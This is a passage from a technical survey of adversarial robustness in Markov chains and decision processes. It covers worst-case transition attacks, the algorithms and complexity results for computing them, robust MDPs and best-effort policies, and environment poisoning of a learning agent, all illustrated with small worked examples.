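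In the message protocol, the gap is much wider. Suppose a jammed attempt always fails, and the probability of delivery within four steps must be above 0.95. One jam is enough to break this requirement, because it leaves the sender a single attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.9. Jamming the first attempt uses one jam per message. The attacker could instead jam the second attempt, which the sender makes for only a tenth of its messages. This also lowers the probability of delivery to 0.9, but uses an average of only 0.1 jams per message. To lower it to 0.95, the attacker needs to jam only 44% of second attempts, so the expected breaking point is about 0.044 jams per message.

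For the worst-case breaking point, Grover and colleagues add the number of remaining disturbances to the state, much as the copies in the three-step example record the remaining steps. The attacker may need to remember this number, but it needs no other memory. In another of their examples, an attacker with three disturbances can break the policy only by leaving the system alone in a certain state while all three remain and disturbing it in that same state when two or one remain.

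Without a deadline, a finite number of jams can only delay a message, which gets through soon after the jamming ends. For such cases, Grover and colleagues measure the long-run share of steps with a disturbance. To block a message forever, the attacker has to jam every attempt, or every second step, so the worst-case frequency is 0.5. Lowering the probability of delivery to 0.95 requires doing this in only 5% of runs, which gives an expected frequency of 0.025. An attacker who wants to drive a system into a hazard, however, can stop as soon as the system has entered it.

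When an agent learns from many separate runs, called episodes, researchers often limit the total change in the transition probabilities across all episodes. They measure the agent's performance by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single policy. If the transition probabilities stay fixed, known algorithms keep the regret after T episodes to the order of √T, even when an adversary sets the losses, so the average regret per episode approaches zero as T grows.

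*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin et al., 2023) gives an algorithm whose regret over T episodes is of the order of √T + C, where C measures the total corruption of the transition probabilities. Corruption of up to √T therefore leaves the order of the regret unchanged. Over a million episodes, this allows a total corruption of about 1,000, or an average of 0.001 per episode. But if an attacker makes changes of a constant size in every episode, C grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee no longer ensures that the average regret per episode approaches zero.

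Jin and colleagues say that learning with vanishing average regret is impossible if the adversary can change the transitions without limit. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reports a newer result that qualifies this. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee against such an adversary over T episodes is on the order of √((SA)ᴴ · T). Average regret therefore shrinks as T grows, but with ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, this expression divided by T falls below one unit of loss only after about ten trillion episodes.

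## Computing the worst attack

Finding a fixed attacker's worst attack is an optimisation problem over the matrix X of changes to the transition probabilities. Under a max-distance budget, the conditions on X are linear, but the satisfaction probability is harder to handle. Oakley and colleagues point out that it is linear in X for a requirement about the next step and quadratic for one about the step after that. In general it is non-convex, so it can have several local minima with different values.

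### Two ways to search

Oakley and colleagues search for the worst attack with sequential least squares programming (SLSQP), a standard routine for optimisation under constraints. At each step, the routine approximates the satisfaction probability near the current point by a simple curved surface, then moves towards the lowest permitted point on that surface. It repeats these steps until it can't reduce the probability any further.

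The routine needs the satisfaction probability for many different X, and Oakley and colleagues compute it in two ways. The first runs the model checker PRISM on the attacked chain again for every X. The second uses a tool called PARAM to replace each vulnerable probability with a variable and derive one formula for the satisfaction probability, so the search only has to substitute numbers into it.

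One way to derive such a formula, which goes back to Daws, is to remove states one at a time. Removing state s adds P(u, s) · P(s, v) / (1 − P(s, s)) to the probability of moving from u to v. In the message protocol with the dead end *broken*, let l be the probability that *try* leads to *lost* and b the probability that it leads to *broken*. Removing *lost* gives *try* a transition to itself with probability l. Removing *try* then divides the probability of delivery, 1 − l − b, by 1 − l. The message eventually arrives with probability

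(1 − l − b) / (1 − l),

which is 8/9 for l = b = 0.1, as before.

Oakley and colleagues timed both methods on random grids where a robot must reach a goal without entering a certain cell. The robot has no deadline, and the attacker controls 5, 10 or 20 listed transitions.

| States | Vulnerable transitions | Model checker at every step | Formula first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.354 s | 0.128 s |
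| 25 | 10 | 2.4 s | 125 s |
| 25 | 20 | 4.9 s | time-out |
| 100 | 5 | 12 s | 3.1 s |
| 100 | 10 | 24 s | 720 s |
| 100 | 20 | 68 s | time-out |
| 225 | 5 | 59 s | time-out |
| 225 | 10 | 135 s | time-out |
| 225 | 20 | 290 s | time-out |

With 25 states and 10 vulnerable transitions, deriving the formula takes 124 of the 125 seconds, and the search that follows takes one second, less than half the time of the first method. The formula's length is the problem. No product in the fraction that Chatterjee's proof uses contains the same transition twice, so n vulnerable transitions can produce up to 2ⁿ different terms in both the numerator and the denominator. That is 32 terms for 5 transitions and more than a million for 20.

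The formula does not depend on the budget, so it can still be useful to a designer who wants to try many values of ε on a few transitions. However, relying on a formula restricts the choice of requirement, because nobody knows how to derive such formulas for all of PCTL*.

### What a search can prove

A local search can prove a system vulnerable by finding a harmful enough attack, but it cannot prove the system robust, because it may stop at a local optimum and miss a worse attack. Similarly, failing to find an adversarial example for a neural network does not prove that the network is robust.

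A gradient search for the worst attack can fail if it starts at the nominal chain, as it does for the robot that has to visit two shelves before its battery fails. A fixed attacker does the same harm whichever shelf it makes less likely, so the robot's probability of success has a local maximum at the nominal chain, where the gradient is zero. The search therefore stops at once and reports no loss.

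Starting from several random points can solve that problem, but not always. In the message protocol without a deadline, a structure-preserving attacker with a budget of 0.9 can do harm only by deleting *try* → *delivered*. The objective is constant everywhere else, so a gradient search has nothing to guide it to that deletion.

The first search method works for any requirement that a model checker can evaluate and any threat model whose limits can be written as constraints. It therefore covers threat models with a total Euclidean budget or with rows that change together, for which exact methods are often too slow.

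### Finding the worst row by sorting

When each row has its own budget, an exact method exists. It is the backward calculation for deadlines with one change: at every step, the attacker chooses the worst permitted row. If x(s, k) is the lowest probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps, then

x(s, k) = min Σ p(s′) · x(s′, k − 1),

where the minimum runs over all permitted rows p for state s. Repeating this step is known as robust value iteration.

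To find the minimum, the attacker sorts the next states by value and moves probability from the best to the worst. When either state's probability reaches its limit, the attacker moves on to the next best or next worst state, and stops when the two are the same state.

Take a row whose next states have the values 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0:

| Budget | Value 1 | Value 0.6 | Value 0.2 | Value 0 | Weighted average |
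|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| max distance 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| L1 distance 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| L1 distance 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.42 |

With a max distance of 0.1, the attacker lowers the probabilities of the two best next states by 0.1 each and raises those of the two worst by 0.1 each. With an L1 distance of 0.1, it can move only 0.05 of probability, and it moves all of it from the best next state to the worst. An L1 distance of 0.4 lets the attacker move 0.2, the same total as under the max distance. This does more harm because the attacker can move the full 0.2 from the best state to the worst, without using the two middle states.

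For a row with n entries and a max-distance budget, the sorting method takes on the order of n log n operations, according to *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which uses a procedure from Behzadian, Petrik and Ho. A general-purpose solver would need on the order of n^3.5 operations, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of digits in the input.

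### Bounds for a fixed attacker with a deadline

When there is a deadline, the backward calculation gives the adaptive attacker's result, which is a lower bound on the fixed attacker's result. A search over single matrices gives an upper bound, because the worst fixed attack is at least as bad as the one the search finds.

In the three-step example from the comparison of fixed and adaptive attackers, the value without an attack is 0.895. The backward calculation gives a bound of 0.84, and a search over single matrices gives a bound of 0.88. With a tolerated loss of 0.03, the value must not fall below 0.865. This threshold lies between the two bounds, so they are not enough to determine whether the system is robust against a fixed attacker.

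Splitting the perturbation set narrows the gap. In the example, the fixed attacker chooses one probability of staying in state *a*, between 0.2 and 0.4. This probability lies in either the lower half of the range, from 0.2 to 0.3, or the upper half, from 0.3 to 0.4. An adaptive attacker confined to one half has less room to vary its rows. The backward calculation gives 0.88 for the lower half and 0.86 for the upper half, so the fixed attacker cannot get below 0.86. With four equal parts, the bound rises to 0.87. The loss is then at most 0.025, so the system is robust for a tolerance of 0.03.

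This works well for a few vulnerable transitions. With 20 that can vary independently, halving every range already produces about a million parts.

### Exact answers without a deadline

When there is no deadline, fixed and adaptive attackers with separate row budgets do equal harm, so one exact method works for both. Robust value iteration still works, because its values rise towards the true worst case as the number of steps grows. If the analyst stops early, the result is too low, but a system that passes the test is still robust.

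Robust policy iteration is an alternative that often needs few rounds. Each round evaluates the current attacked chain exactly, sorts the next states of every vulnerable row by the resulting values, and replaces each of those rows with the worst permitted one. The algorithm stops when no row changes.

In the small chain with a hazard, suppose the attacker controls state 1, may add transitions and has a max distance of 0.1. Without an attack or a deadline, the values are 1 at the goal, 0.952 in state 1, 0.571 in state 0 and 0 at the hazard. After sorting the states by value, the attacker takes 0.1 of probability each from the goal and state 1, and gives 0.1 each to state 0 and the hazard. In the attacked chain, the values of states 1 and 0 are 0.795 and 0.477. The order has not changed, so the method stops. Oakley and colleagues drew this same attack for a deadline of ten steps. Their search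 found the true worst attack because the same row is the worst choice at every step in this chain.

Policy iteration also shows when a search is reliable. A small shift of probability in the row for state s changes the satisfaction probability by the expected number of visits to s multiplied by the change in the row's weighted average. If no small permitted change to any row does further harm, then every row that the system visits is already the worst one for the current values, and policy iteration would not change it either. So when there is no deadline and each row has its own budget, a search can miss the worst attack only because of flat regions, as in the message protocol, or vulnerable states that the system does not yet visit. The problems in the timing experiments met both conditions, so the searches probably found the worst attacks, though exact methods were available.

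### The linear program

Chen, Feng and colleagues turn the whole problem into a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. For an attacker who wants to keep the system from its goal, the program looks for the largest values y(s) such that y is 1 at the goal and, in every other state,

y(s) ≤ Σ p(s′) · y(s′) for every permitted row p.

Before solving for the values of the states, one has to find all states from which the attacker can keep the system away from the goal forever, and set their values to 0. Otherwise a state from which the attacker can trap the system in a loop could keep the value 1.

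It is enough to check the corners of the set of permitted rows, but there can be far too many of them. A row with 100 equally likely next states and a max distance of 0.01 has about 10²⁹ corners, one for each way of choosing which 50 entries to double. In earlier work, Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska dealt with this by using the ellipsoid method, which needs only a fast way to find a constraint that the current values violate, rather than a list of all the constraints.

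Chen, Feng and colleagues use duality instead, so that an ordinary solver can do the work. They replace the infinite family of constraints for each state with a few linear constraints and some extra variables. For a max-distance budget, one of these is a cut-off λ. Let l(s′) and u(s′) be the lower and upper limits for an entry. For any λ, the weighted average that the attacker can reach is at least

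λ + Σ l(s′) · (excess of y(s′) over λ) − Σ u(s′) · (shortfall of y(s′) below λ),

where the first sum covers next states with values above λ and the second those with values below it. In the row worked out above, λ = 0.4 gives

0.4 + 0.3 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.2 − 0.3 · 0.2 − 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.48,

which is exactly the result of sorting. A poor choice such as λ = 0.7 gives 0.46, which is still a valid lower bound. A solution of the linear program therefore comes with its own proof. Anyone who doubts that a system is robust can take the values and cut-offs and check them with simple arithmetic.

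### Which problems are easy and which are hard

The table summarises what researchers know about computing the exact result. "Polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

| Requirement | Budget | Attacker | Exact result |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal eventually | max or L1 distance, per row | fixed or adaptive | polynomial |
| goal within k steps | max or L1 distance, per row | adaptive | k rounds of sorting |
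| goal within k steps | max or L1 distance, per row | fixed | bounds from sorting and search |
| goal eventually | one total L1 distance | fixed | Square-Root-Sum hard |
| nested PCTL formula | limits on each entry | adaptive | polynomial |
| nested PCTL formula | limits on each entry | fixed | Square-Root-Sum hard |
| discounted cost, fixed discount factor | max or L1 distance, per row | fixed or adaptive | strongly polynomial |
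| discounted cost, fixed discount factor | Lp distance with integer p > 1, per row | fixed or adaptive | root-sum hard |

The Square-Root-Sum problem asks whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ is at most y, for given whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and y. The sum can be so close to y that one needs a great many digits to tell which is larger. Whether a polynomial-time method exists has been an open question since 1976. Nor has anyone shown that the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers can be checked efficiently. A problem is Square-Root-Sum hard if an efficient exact method for it would also solve Square-Root-Sum efficiently. Showing that a problem is hard in this sense is weaker than proving that it has no efficient exact method.

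### Why a total budget leads to square roots

An attacker with one L1 budget for the whole matrix must decide how to divide it among the rows. Chen, Feng and colleagues use a family of small chains to show that the best division can involve square roots. A version with two routes shows why.

A system takes route 1 or route 2 with probability ½ each. At the start of route 1, it reaches the goal with probability 0.4, fails with probability 0.2, and goes to a relay with probability 0.4. The relay sends it back to the start of the route with probability 0.5 and otherwise makes it fail. Route 2 works the same way, but the first three probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The attacker can shift probability at each relay from returning to failing. If it shifts x₁ on route 1 and x₂ on route 2, the system succeeds with probability

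½ · 1/(2 + x₁) + ½ · 0.5/(1.5 + x₂).

Suppose the total L1 budget is 0.4, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.2. The attacker does best when a little more effort would do equal harm on both routes, that is, when 1/(2 + x₁)² = 0.5/(1.5 + x₂)², or 2 + x₁ = √2(1.5 + x₂). This gives x₁ ≈ 0.167 and x₂ ≈ 0.033, and the worst success probability is (1.5 + √2)/7.4 ≈ 0.3938. This value is irrational, so a linear program with rational coefficients, whose optimal value is always rational, cannot give it exactly. With many routes, comparing the worst case with a threshold means comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number.

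In the example, the difficulty matters little in practice. If the attacker uses the whole perturbation allowance on route 1, the success probability is 0.3939, compared with 0.3938 under the worst attack. Chen, Feng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the difficulty by showing that a computer can solve the decision problem with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

For small budgets, the rule about slopes given above yields an estimate that requires little more than inverting one matrix. Each row contributes a term equal to the expected number of visits, times half the L1 budget, times the difference in value between the best and the worst next state that the attacker can change. The estimated loss is the sum of these terms if each row has its own budget, or the largest term if there is one total budget. For the chain of ten relays with a budget of 0.02 in every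 row, the estimated probability of delivery is 0.813, compared with a true value of 0.817. For a total budget of 0.02, the estimate is 0.895, which is correct. A designer can also use the estimate to decide which row to protect first.

### Why nested formulas lead to square roots

Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska find the same obstacle for nested PCTL formulas against a fixed attacker, even though each entry has its own limits. A formula can require that a certain path has a certain probability. Suppose three vulnerable transitions have probabilities p, q and r, and the formula contains three statements that require

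p · q = 0.02, q · r = 0.02 and r · p = 0.02.

The only solution is p = q = r = √0.02 ≈ 0.141. With enough such groups and one more statement about the sum of the probabilities, deciding whether some permitted chain satisfies the formula becomes the Square-Root-Sum problem. An attacker looking for a chain that violates a requirement faces this question. Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska report that earlier work had already shown model checking for this case to be NP-hard, which also makes an efficient method unlikely.

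The argument applies only to a fixed attacker, because one chain must satisfy all three equations at once. If the attacker is adaptive, a model checker can treat each statement separately, as an ordinary reachability problem.

The robustness problem that Oakley and colleagues pose is therefore easy for plain reachability under all four of their threat models, but it becomes hard for the nested formulas that their definitions also allow.

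### Discounted costs

Exact computation for discounted costs became much better understood in 2026. Researchers want a strongly polynomial method, in which the number of additions, multiplications and comparisons depends only on the numbers of states and actions. In an ordinary polynomial method, that count may also depend on how many digits the probabilities have.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for max-distance budgets when the discount factor γ is fixed. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so a certain gap between the current row and the worst row halves within a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the number of states. Sorting produces only rows in which almost every entry is unchanged, shifted by the full budget, or equal to 0 or 1. This limits the range of sizes the gap can take, and so how many times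 it can halve. The proof needs a lemma about the kind of sum that defines the gap. Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently found a stronger version of a theorem the proof relies on.

Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues later extended the result to L1 budgets and reduced the bound on the number of rounds for a chain with n states from the order of n⁴ log² n to n³ log² n. The method needs far fewer rounds in practice. They ran it with exact fractions on models with up to 256 states. The number of rounds stayed in the low double digits on four standard benchmarks, including a grid and an inventory problem, and grew in proportion to the number of states on a fifth, which they had designed to slow the method down.

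Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, improve the bounds again with a simpler argument. Under max or L1 budgets, the worst row depends only on the order of the next states' values, not on how far apart they are. For 100 states and γ = 0.9, they prove that evaluating one policy takes at most 5,715 rounds. A Markov chain with S states and L1 budgets requires on the order of S⁴ operations in total.

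They also cover Wasserstein budgets, which weight the probability an attacker moves by the distance between the old and new next states. Such a budget would suit the warehouse robot, because shifting probability to a neighbouring cell would use much less of it than shifting the same amount across the building. A max-distance budget counts both shifts equally.

The linear program described above evaluates one chain or one fixed policy. When the agent chooses its actions, the constraints need to hold for only one action in each state, and the permitted values no longer form a convex set. Zhong and Ye avoid this problem by writing every round of a run of robust policy iteration into a single linear program. For a fixed discount factor, this program has polynomial size, and its solutions give the exact optimal value and all optimal policies that do not depend on the past.

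Suilen and Pérez (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that the worst-case value of a given memoryless deterministic policy can be computed in polynomial time, even if the discount factor is part of the input. This holds whenever linear inequalities describe the permitted rows and each row has its own set.

Roots appear again when the budget is curved. In the row with values 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 lowers the weighted average from 0.62 to 0.62 − 0.1 · √0.59 ≈ 0.543. The square root is the length of the vector of values after their mean is subtracted from each. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues build chains in which such terms add up, and prove that for every whole number p above 1, an exact method for Lp budgets (Euclidean when p = 2) would also solve the root-sum problem for p-th roots.

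### Approximation and current tools

The hardness results for separate row budgets concern exact values. The discounted cost is still easy to approximate, because each round of robust value iteration multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 132 rounds reduce the error by a factor of a million. For a Euclidean budget, each round also has to approximate some square roots, which is fast. An approximation leaves the system's robustness undecided only if the true loss is within the remaining error of the tolerated loss. This method does not work for budgets that link the rows, because the sorting step treats each row separately.

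Software for interval models can handle large systems. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) introduces a package in the programming language Julia that runs robust value iteration on graphics processors. Its developers compared it with two other tools, PRISM and bmdp-tool, on 35 models from the literature, the largest with tens of millions of transitions, and it used less memory than either on every model. By comparison, the largest grid in Oakley and colleagues' timing experiments had 225 states.

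## Attacks on a fixed policy and policies chosen for the worst case

In a Markov chain only the attacker makes choices, but in a Markov decision process the agent does too, so the harm also depends on whether the agent fixed its policy before the attack or can still change it.

### Policy robustness

Oakley and colleagues extend their definition of robustness to an agent with a memoryless deterministic policy σ. The attacker turns the decision process M into another process M′ from the perturbation set, and the agent keeps following σ. The policy is adversarially robust for a requirement φ and a tolerated loss δ if

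Pr(φ in M′ under σ) ≥ Pr(φ in M under σ) − δ for every M′ in the set.

They also prove that a policy's robustness does not depend on the actions it never takes. If two decision processes have the same row for the action σ(s) in every state s, then σ is robust in one exactly when it is robust in the other, because σ induces the same Markov chain in both. For example, if the sender in the message protocol always sends, an attacker achieves nothing by making *wait* lead to the dead end *broken*. A grid with 25 cells and four actions per cell has a table of 100 rows, but only 25 of them matter for any one policy. The methods for Markov chains apply to those 25 rows unchanged.

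The definition limits only how much an attack can reduce a policy's satisfaction probability, so a robust policy can still perform badly. For example, a sender that always waits delivers the message with probability 0. No attack can lower that probability, so the policy is robust even for δ = 0. To choose between policies, a designer has to compare their satisfaction probabilities under the worst attack.

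### When the agent can change its policy

The lemma assumes that the agent sticks to σ. An agent that is still learning, or that recalculates its policy from new data, compares the available actions, so a change to an action it doesn't currently take can affect what it does next.

Suppose an agent has one chance to reach its goal. Action A succeeds with probability 0.95 and action C with probability 0.86, so the agent uses A. An attacker who can change only C's transition probabilities, each by at most 0.1, cannot harm the agent while this policy is fixed. But if the attacker raises C's success probability to 0.96 while the agent is learning, the agent switches to C. When the attack ends, C's success probability returns to 0.86, and the agent is 0.09 less likely to reach its goal than if it had kept using A.

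An attacker who can also lower A to 0.85 during training can make the agent prefer any action whose true probability is above 0.75. The loss can then be almost 0.2, twice what the attacker could cause by attacking A itself after training.

This harm arises because the agent learns in one system and acts in another. If the attack is permanent and the agent learns the attacked system correctly, replanning cannot hurt, because the agent could keep its old policy.

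### The robust Bellman equation

A designer who expects an attack can choose the policy with the best worst case. The usual model is a robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single transition row for each state and action with a set U(s, a) of permitted rows. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory at about the same time and published journal versions in 2005. They studied errors in estimated probabilities rather than attacks, but the mathematics is the same. Iyengar describes the problem as a game in which an adversary observes the policy and then picks the rows that minimise the policy's reward.

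If the sets for different states and actions are independent, the best worst-case value V(s) satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) is the value of moving to s′: the immediate reward plus the discounted worst-case value from there on.
- The sum averages this value over the next states, using the row p.
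- The minimum is the attacker's choice of the worst permitted row, which the sorting method from the previous section finds for max and L1 budgets.
- The maximum is the agent's choice of the action whose worst row does the least harm.

If every set contains only one row, the minimum has no effect and this is the ordinary Bellman equation for decision processes. For the probability of reaching a goal, the rewards are 0, γ is 1 and V is 1 at the goal. Iyengar proves that with discounted rewards the equation has exactly one solution, and that the agent does no worse if it uses only deterministic policies that ignore the past.

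### A radio and a cable

Suppose a sender can transmit by radio (action A) or by cable (action B). A jammer can shift 0.1 of the radio's probability from delivery to loss but cannot affect the cable.

| Action | Delivery without an attack | Delivery under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| A, radio | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| B, cable | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The radio is the ordinary optimum and the cable is the robust optimum. The sender does 0.05 worse with the cable than with the radio when there is no jammer, and 0.05 better when there is one.

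If there is time for a second attempt, the Bellman equation uses the result for one attempt. After a loss, the sender can still deliver with a worst-case probability of 0.90. Using the radio first therefore gives 0.85 + 0.15 · 0.90 = 0.985, and using the cable first gives 0.90 + 0.10 · 0.90 = 0.99. The cable is still the better choice in the worst case, and its disadvantage when there is no jammer is now much smaller. Without a jammer, two attempts by radio succeed with probability 0.9975, only 0.0075 more than two by cable.

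The choice depends on the jammer's budget. If the jammer could shift less than 0.05, the radio would have the better worst case, so a designer who overestimates that budget gives up performance without gaining any protection.

### Who moves first

Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that, under the independence condition, the worst-case value is the same whether the agent commits first, the attacker commits first, or they take turns. In the example, a sender that commits first chooses the cable and gets 0.90. If the jammer commits first, its best attack lowers the radio to 0.85, and a sender that sees this also chooses the cable and gets 0.90. Keeping the policy secret therefore does not improve the guarantee. Seeing the system first still helps when the attack is weak or absent, because the sender can then use the radio.

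The order does matter when the attacker's choice for one action limits its choice for another. Suppose the sender has two radio channels, each with a delivery probability of 0.95, and the jammer can lower that probability by 0.1 on only one of them.

| What the players know | Probability of delivery |
|---|---|
| the jammer sees which channel the sender uses | 0.85 |
| neither sees the other's choice, and the sender tosses a coin | 0.90 |
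| the sender sees which channel the jammer attacks | 0.95 |

In the middle case the sender can publish its policy, as long as the jammer doesn't learn the result of each coin toss in time. Any deterministic policy would give only 0.85 if the jammer knew it. In a similar example by Suilen and colleagues, the expected reward is 55 if the attacker sees the agent's latest action before choosing the probabilities, and 75 if it does not.

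### The price of caution

Xu and Mannor (2006) object in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* that worst-case planning can produce overly conservative policies. In the example with the radio and the cable, if a jammer is present with probability q, the radio delivers with probability 0.95 − 0.1q, which is better than the cable when q is below one half. But q may depend on the policy, because jamming becomes more worthwhile if the sender relies on the radio.

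Sometimes the choice of perturbation set makes a policy very conservative. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that this can happen with separate intervals for each probability, such as the Hoeffding margins described earlier. They recommend sets based on KL divergence, which follow from the likelihood of the data, but these sets help only with estimation error.

Xu and Mannor propose weighing nominal against worst-case performance. If a sender uses the radio with probability w and the cable otherwise, it delivers with probability 0.90 + 0.05w without a jammer and 0.90 − 0.05w with one. By choosing w, the designer can set any compromise between using only the cable and using only the radio. When only the rewards are uncertain, their method computes all the efficient compromises. When the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the best compromise may depend on the past, and finding it is intractable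 in general.

Designers often know more than the outer limit of the perturbation. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use nested sets, each with a confidence level. Suppose the designer is 80% confident that the jammer can shift at most 0.02, and certain that it cannot shift more than 0.1. The worst expected shift is then 0.8 · 0.02 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.036. The radio delivers with probability 0.914 and is again the better choice. Xu and Mannor prove that such problems always reduce to an ordinary robust decision process with a single set, here one with a budget of 0.036. The 80% is hard to justify, since data on past interference may be a poor guide to a new attacker.

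An agent can also learn which system it faces. Iyengar notes that a policy that takes the past into account can do better than a memoryless one against a fixed attacker. A sender that transmits 200 radio messages should expect to lose about 10 without a jammer and 30 with one, so after such a trial it can usually tell which channel is better. An adaptive jammer could mislead the sender by staying quiet during the trial.

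### Best-effort policies

Worst-case planning also leaves ties unresolved. If the cable's delivery probability were 0.85, the cable and the radio would have the same worst case, and a solver could return either, even though the radio would be better whenever the jammer used less than its full power.

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for such cases in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. One policy strictly dominates another if its expected reward is at least as high in every permitted system and higher in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They look for best-effort policies that also have the highest worst-case expected reward.

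In their two-state example, the agent earns 1 per step in state 2 and nothing in state 1, where it starts. Action a₁ moves it from state 1 to state 2 with probability ξ, and action a₂ does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. From state 2 it returns to state 1 half the time. In the worst case ξ is 0 and the agent never leaves state 1, so every policy earns 0 and all are optimal by the worst-case criterion. But for every positive ξ, always choosing a₂ earns more than any other policy. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, it earns about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for always choosing a₁.

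Abate and colleagues prove that if the rows for different states are independent, some policy is best-effort and also has the best worst case. Any policy that dominates one with the best worst case must have the best worst case too, because it does at least as well in every system. So if only one policy has the best worst case, that policy is best-effort.

If several policies tie, the algorithm compares their rewards in the most favourable permitted system. If one policy wins this comparison, it is also undominated, for the same reason. If a tie remains, the algorithm compares how fast each policy's reward changes as the system moves away from the worst case or the best case.

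They tested this on grids where a robot sometimes slips and stays where it is. For each direction the robot had two actions. One had a fixed probability of slipping, and the other's could be equal or lower. The model checker PRISM treated the two as equally good and tended to return whichever came first in the input file. In a grid with 10,000 states, it chose the better action in 85% of states when that action came first, but in only 21% when it came second. Adding the comparison of best cases raised this to 100% in every test. The comparison roughly doubled the running time on small grids but added only about a tenth on the largest.

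The rule only breaks exact ties. With the cable at 0.90, always using the cable is the only policy with the best worst case, so it is best-effort, even though another policy does 0.05 better when there is no jammer. Abate and colleagues leave policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case to future work.

### Environment poisoning

Some attackers want the agent to adopt a particular policy. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study an attacker who knows the decision process and changes it during training so that a target policy σ* looks best to the agent. Let T be the original table, T′ the attacked one and ρ(σ, T′) the long-run average reward per step of policy σ in the attacked system. The attacker solves this problem:

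minimise the cost of changing T to T′, subject to

ρ(σ*, T′) ≥ ρ(σ, T′) + m for every other deterministic policy σ, and

T′(s, a, s′) ≥ κ · T(s, a, s′) for every transition.

The margin m makes the target policy clearly better than the alternatives. The attacker may add transitions, but the small positive number κ prevents it from deleting any. The cost can be the largest L1 distance in any row or a combination of the distances in all rows. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the system keeps returning to all its states under every policy.

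With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ policies to compare with the target. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that checking the 100 policies that differ from the target in a single state is enough.

In a small example of such an attack, a machine earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing while it is down. Setting A keeps it running with probability 0.9 at each step, and setting B with probability 0.8. When it is down, it restarts with probability 0.5 per step. In the long run, the machine runs 83.3% of the time with A and 71.4% with B. The attacker wants the agent to learn B, with a margin of 0.01.

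The attacker can lower A's probability from 0.9 to 0.79, an L1 change of 0.22 in one row. It then interferes only when the agent tries A, which happens less and less often. Alternatively, it can lower A's probability and raise B's by about 0.054 each, which halves the largest change in any row. But the agent will keep using B, so the attacker has to interfere for as long as the agent is learning.

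The first attack changes only a row that the target policy never uses. By the lemma of Oakley and colleagues, it would have no effect on an agent already committed to B, so it works entirely by changing the agent's choice. Once the agent has settled on B, every transition it experiences is genuine. A defender who counts transitions therefore sees nothing wrong, even though the machine runs 12 percentage points less than it could.

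Robust planning would not undo this attack. Suppose the agent has learned probabilities of 0.79 for A and 0.80 for B, and allows for an error of 0.11 in each. The worst cases are 0.68 for A and 0.69 for B, so the agent still chooses B. It does get a valid guarantee that the machine will run at least 61.7% of the time.

### When poisoning succeeds and what it costs

Changing transitions cannot always produce the target policy. If every state and action earns the same reward, all policies earn the same average reward under any transitions, so no attack can make the target policy better than the others.

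Rakhsha and colleagues give a condition that guarantees success. The attack behind it redirects unwanted actions towards the state with the lowest value under the target policy. Take an action that is currently better than the target's action in the same state, and let g be its advantage in value. Let h be the value it would lose if the attacker redirected practically all its probability to the lowest-valued state. Let D be the longest expected travel time between any two states under the target policy. The attack succeeds if

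g + m · (1 + D) ≤ h

for every such action, with a similar condition for actions that are only slightly worse than the target's. The attacker needs to redirect at most a fraction (g + m(1 + D))/h of the action's probability.

For the machine, g is 0.143, D is 5 and h is 1.286. With m = 0.01 the fraction is 0.158, which limits the L1 cost to 0.32, although only 0.22 is needed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it guarantees success only for margins up to 0.19, while changing A's row alone could produce a margin of almost 0.38. Rakhsha and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the cost, but it is weak in their experiments because it is proportional to κ, which they set to 0.0001.

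The general problem is non-convex, because changing the transitions also changes how often the system visits each state. If the attacker does not change the target policy's own rows, the problem becomes convex and splits into a separate small problem for each remaining row. On a chain of 100 states, solving this version took about 1.2 seconds, while approximately solving the general problem took 157 seconds. In a four-state version, no attack on the transitions was possible for margins above 0.85.

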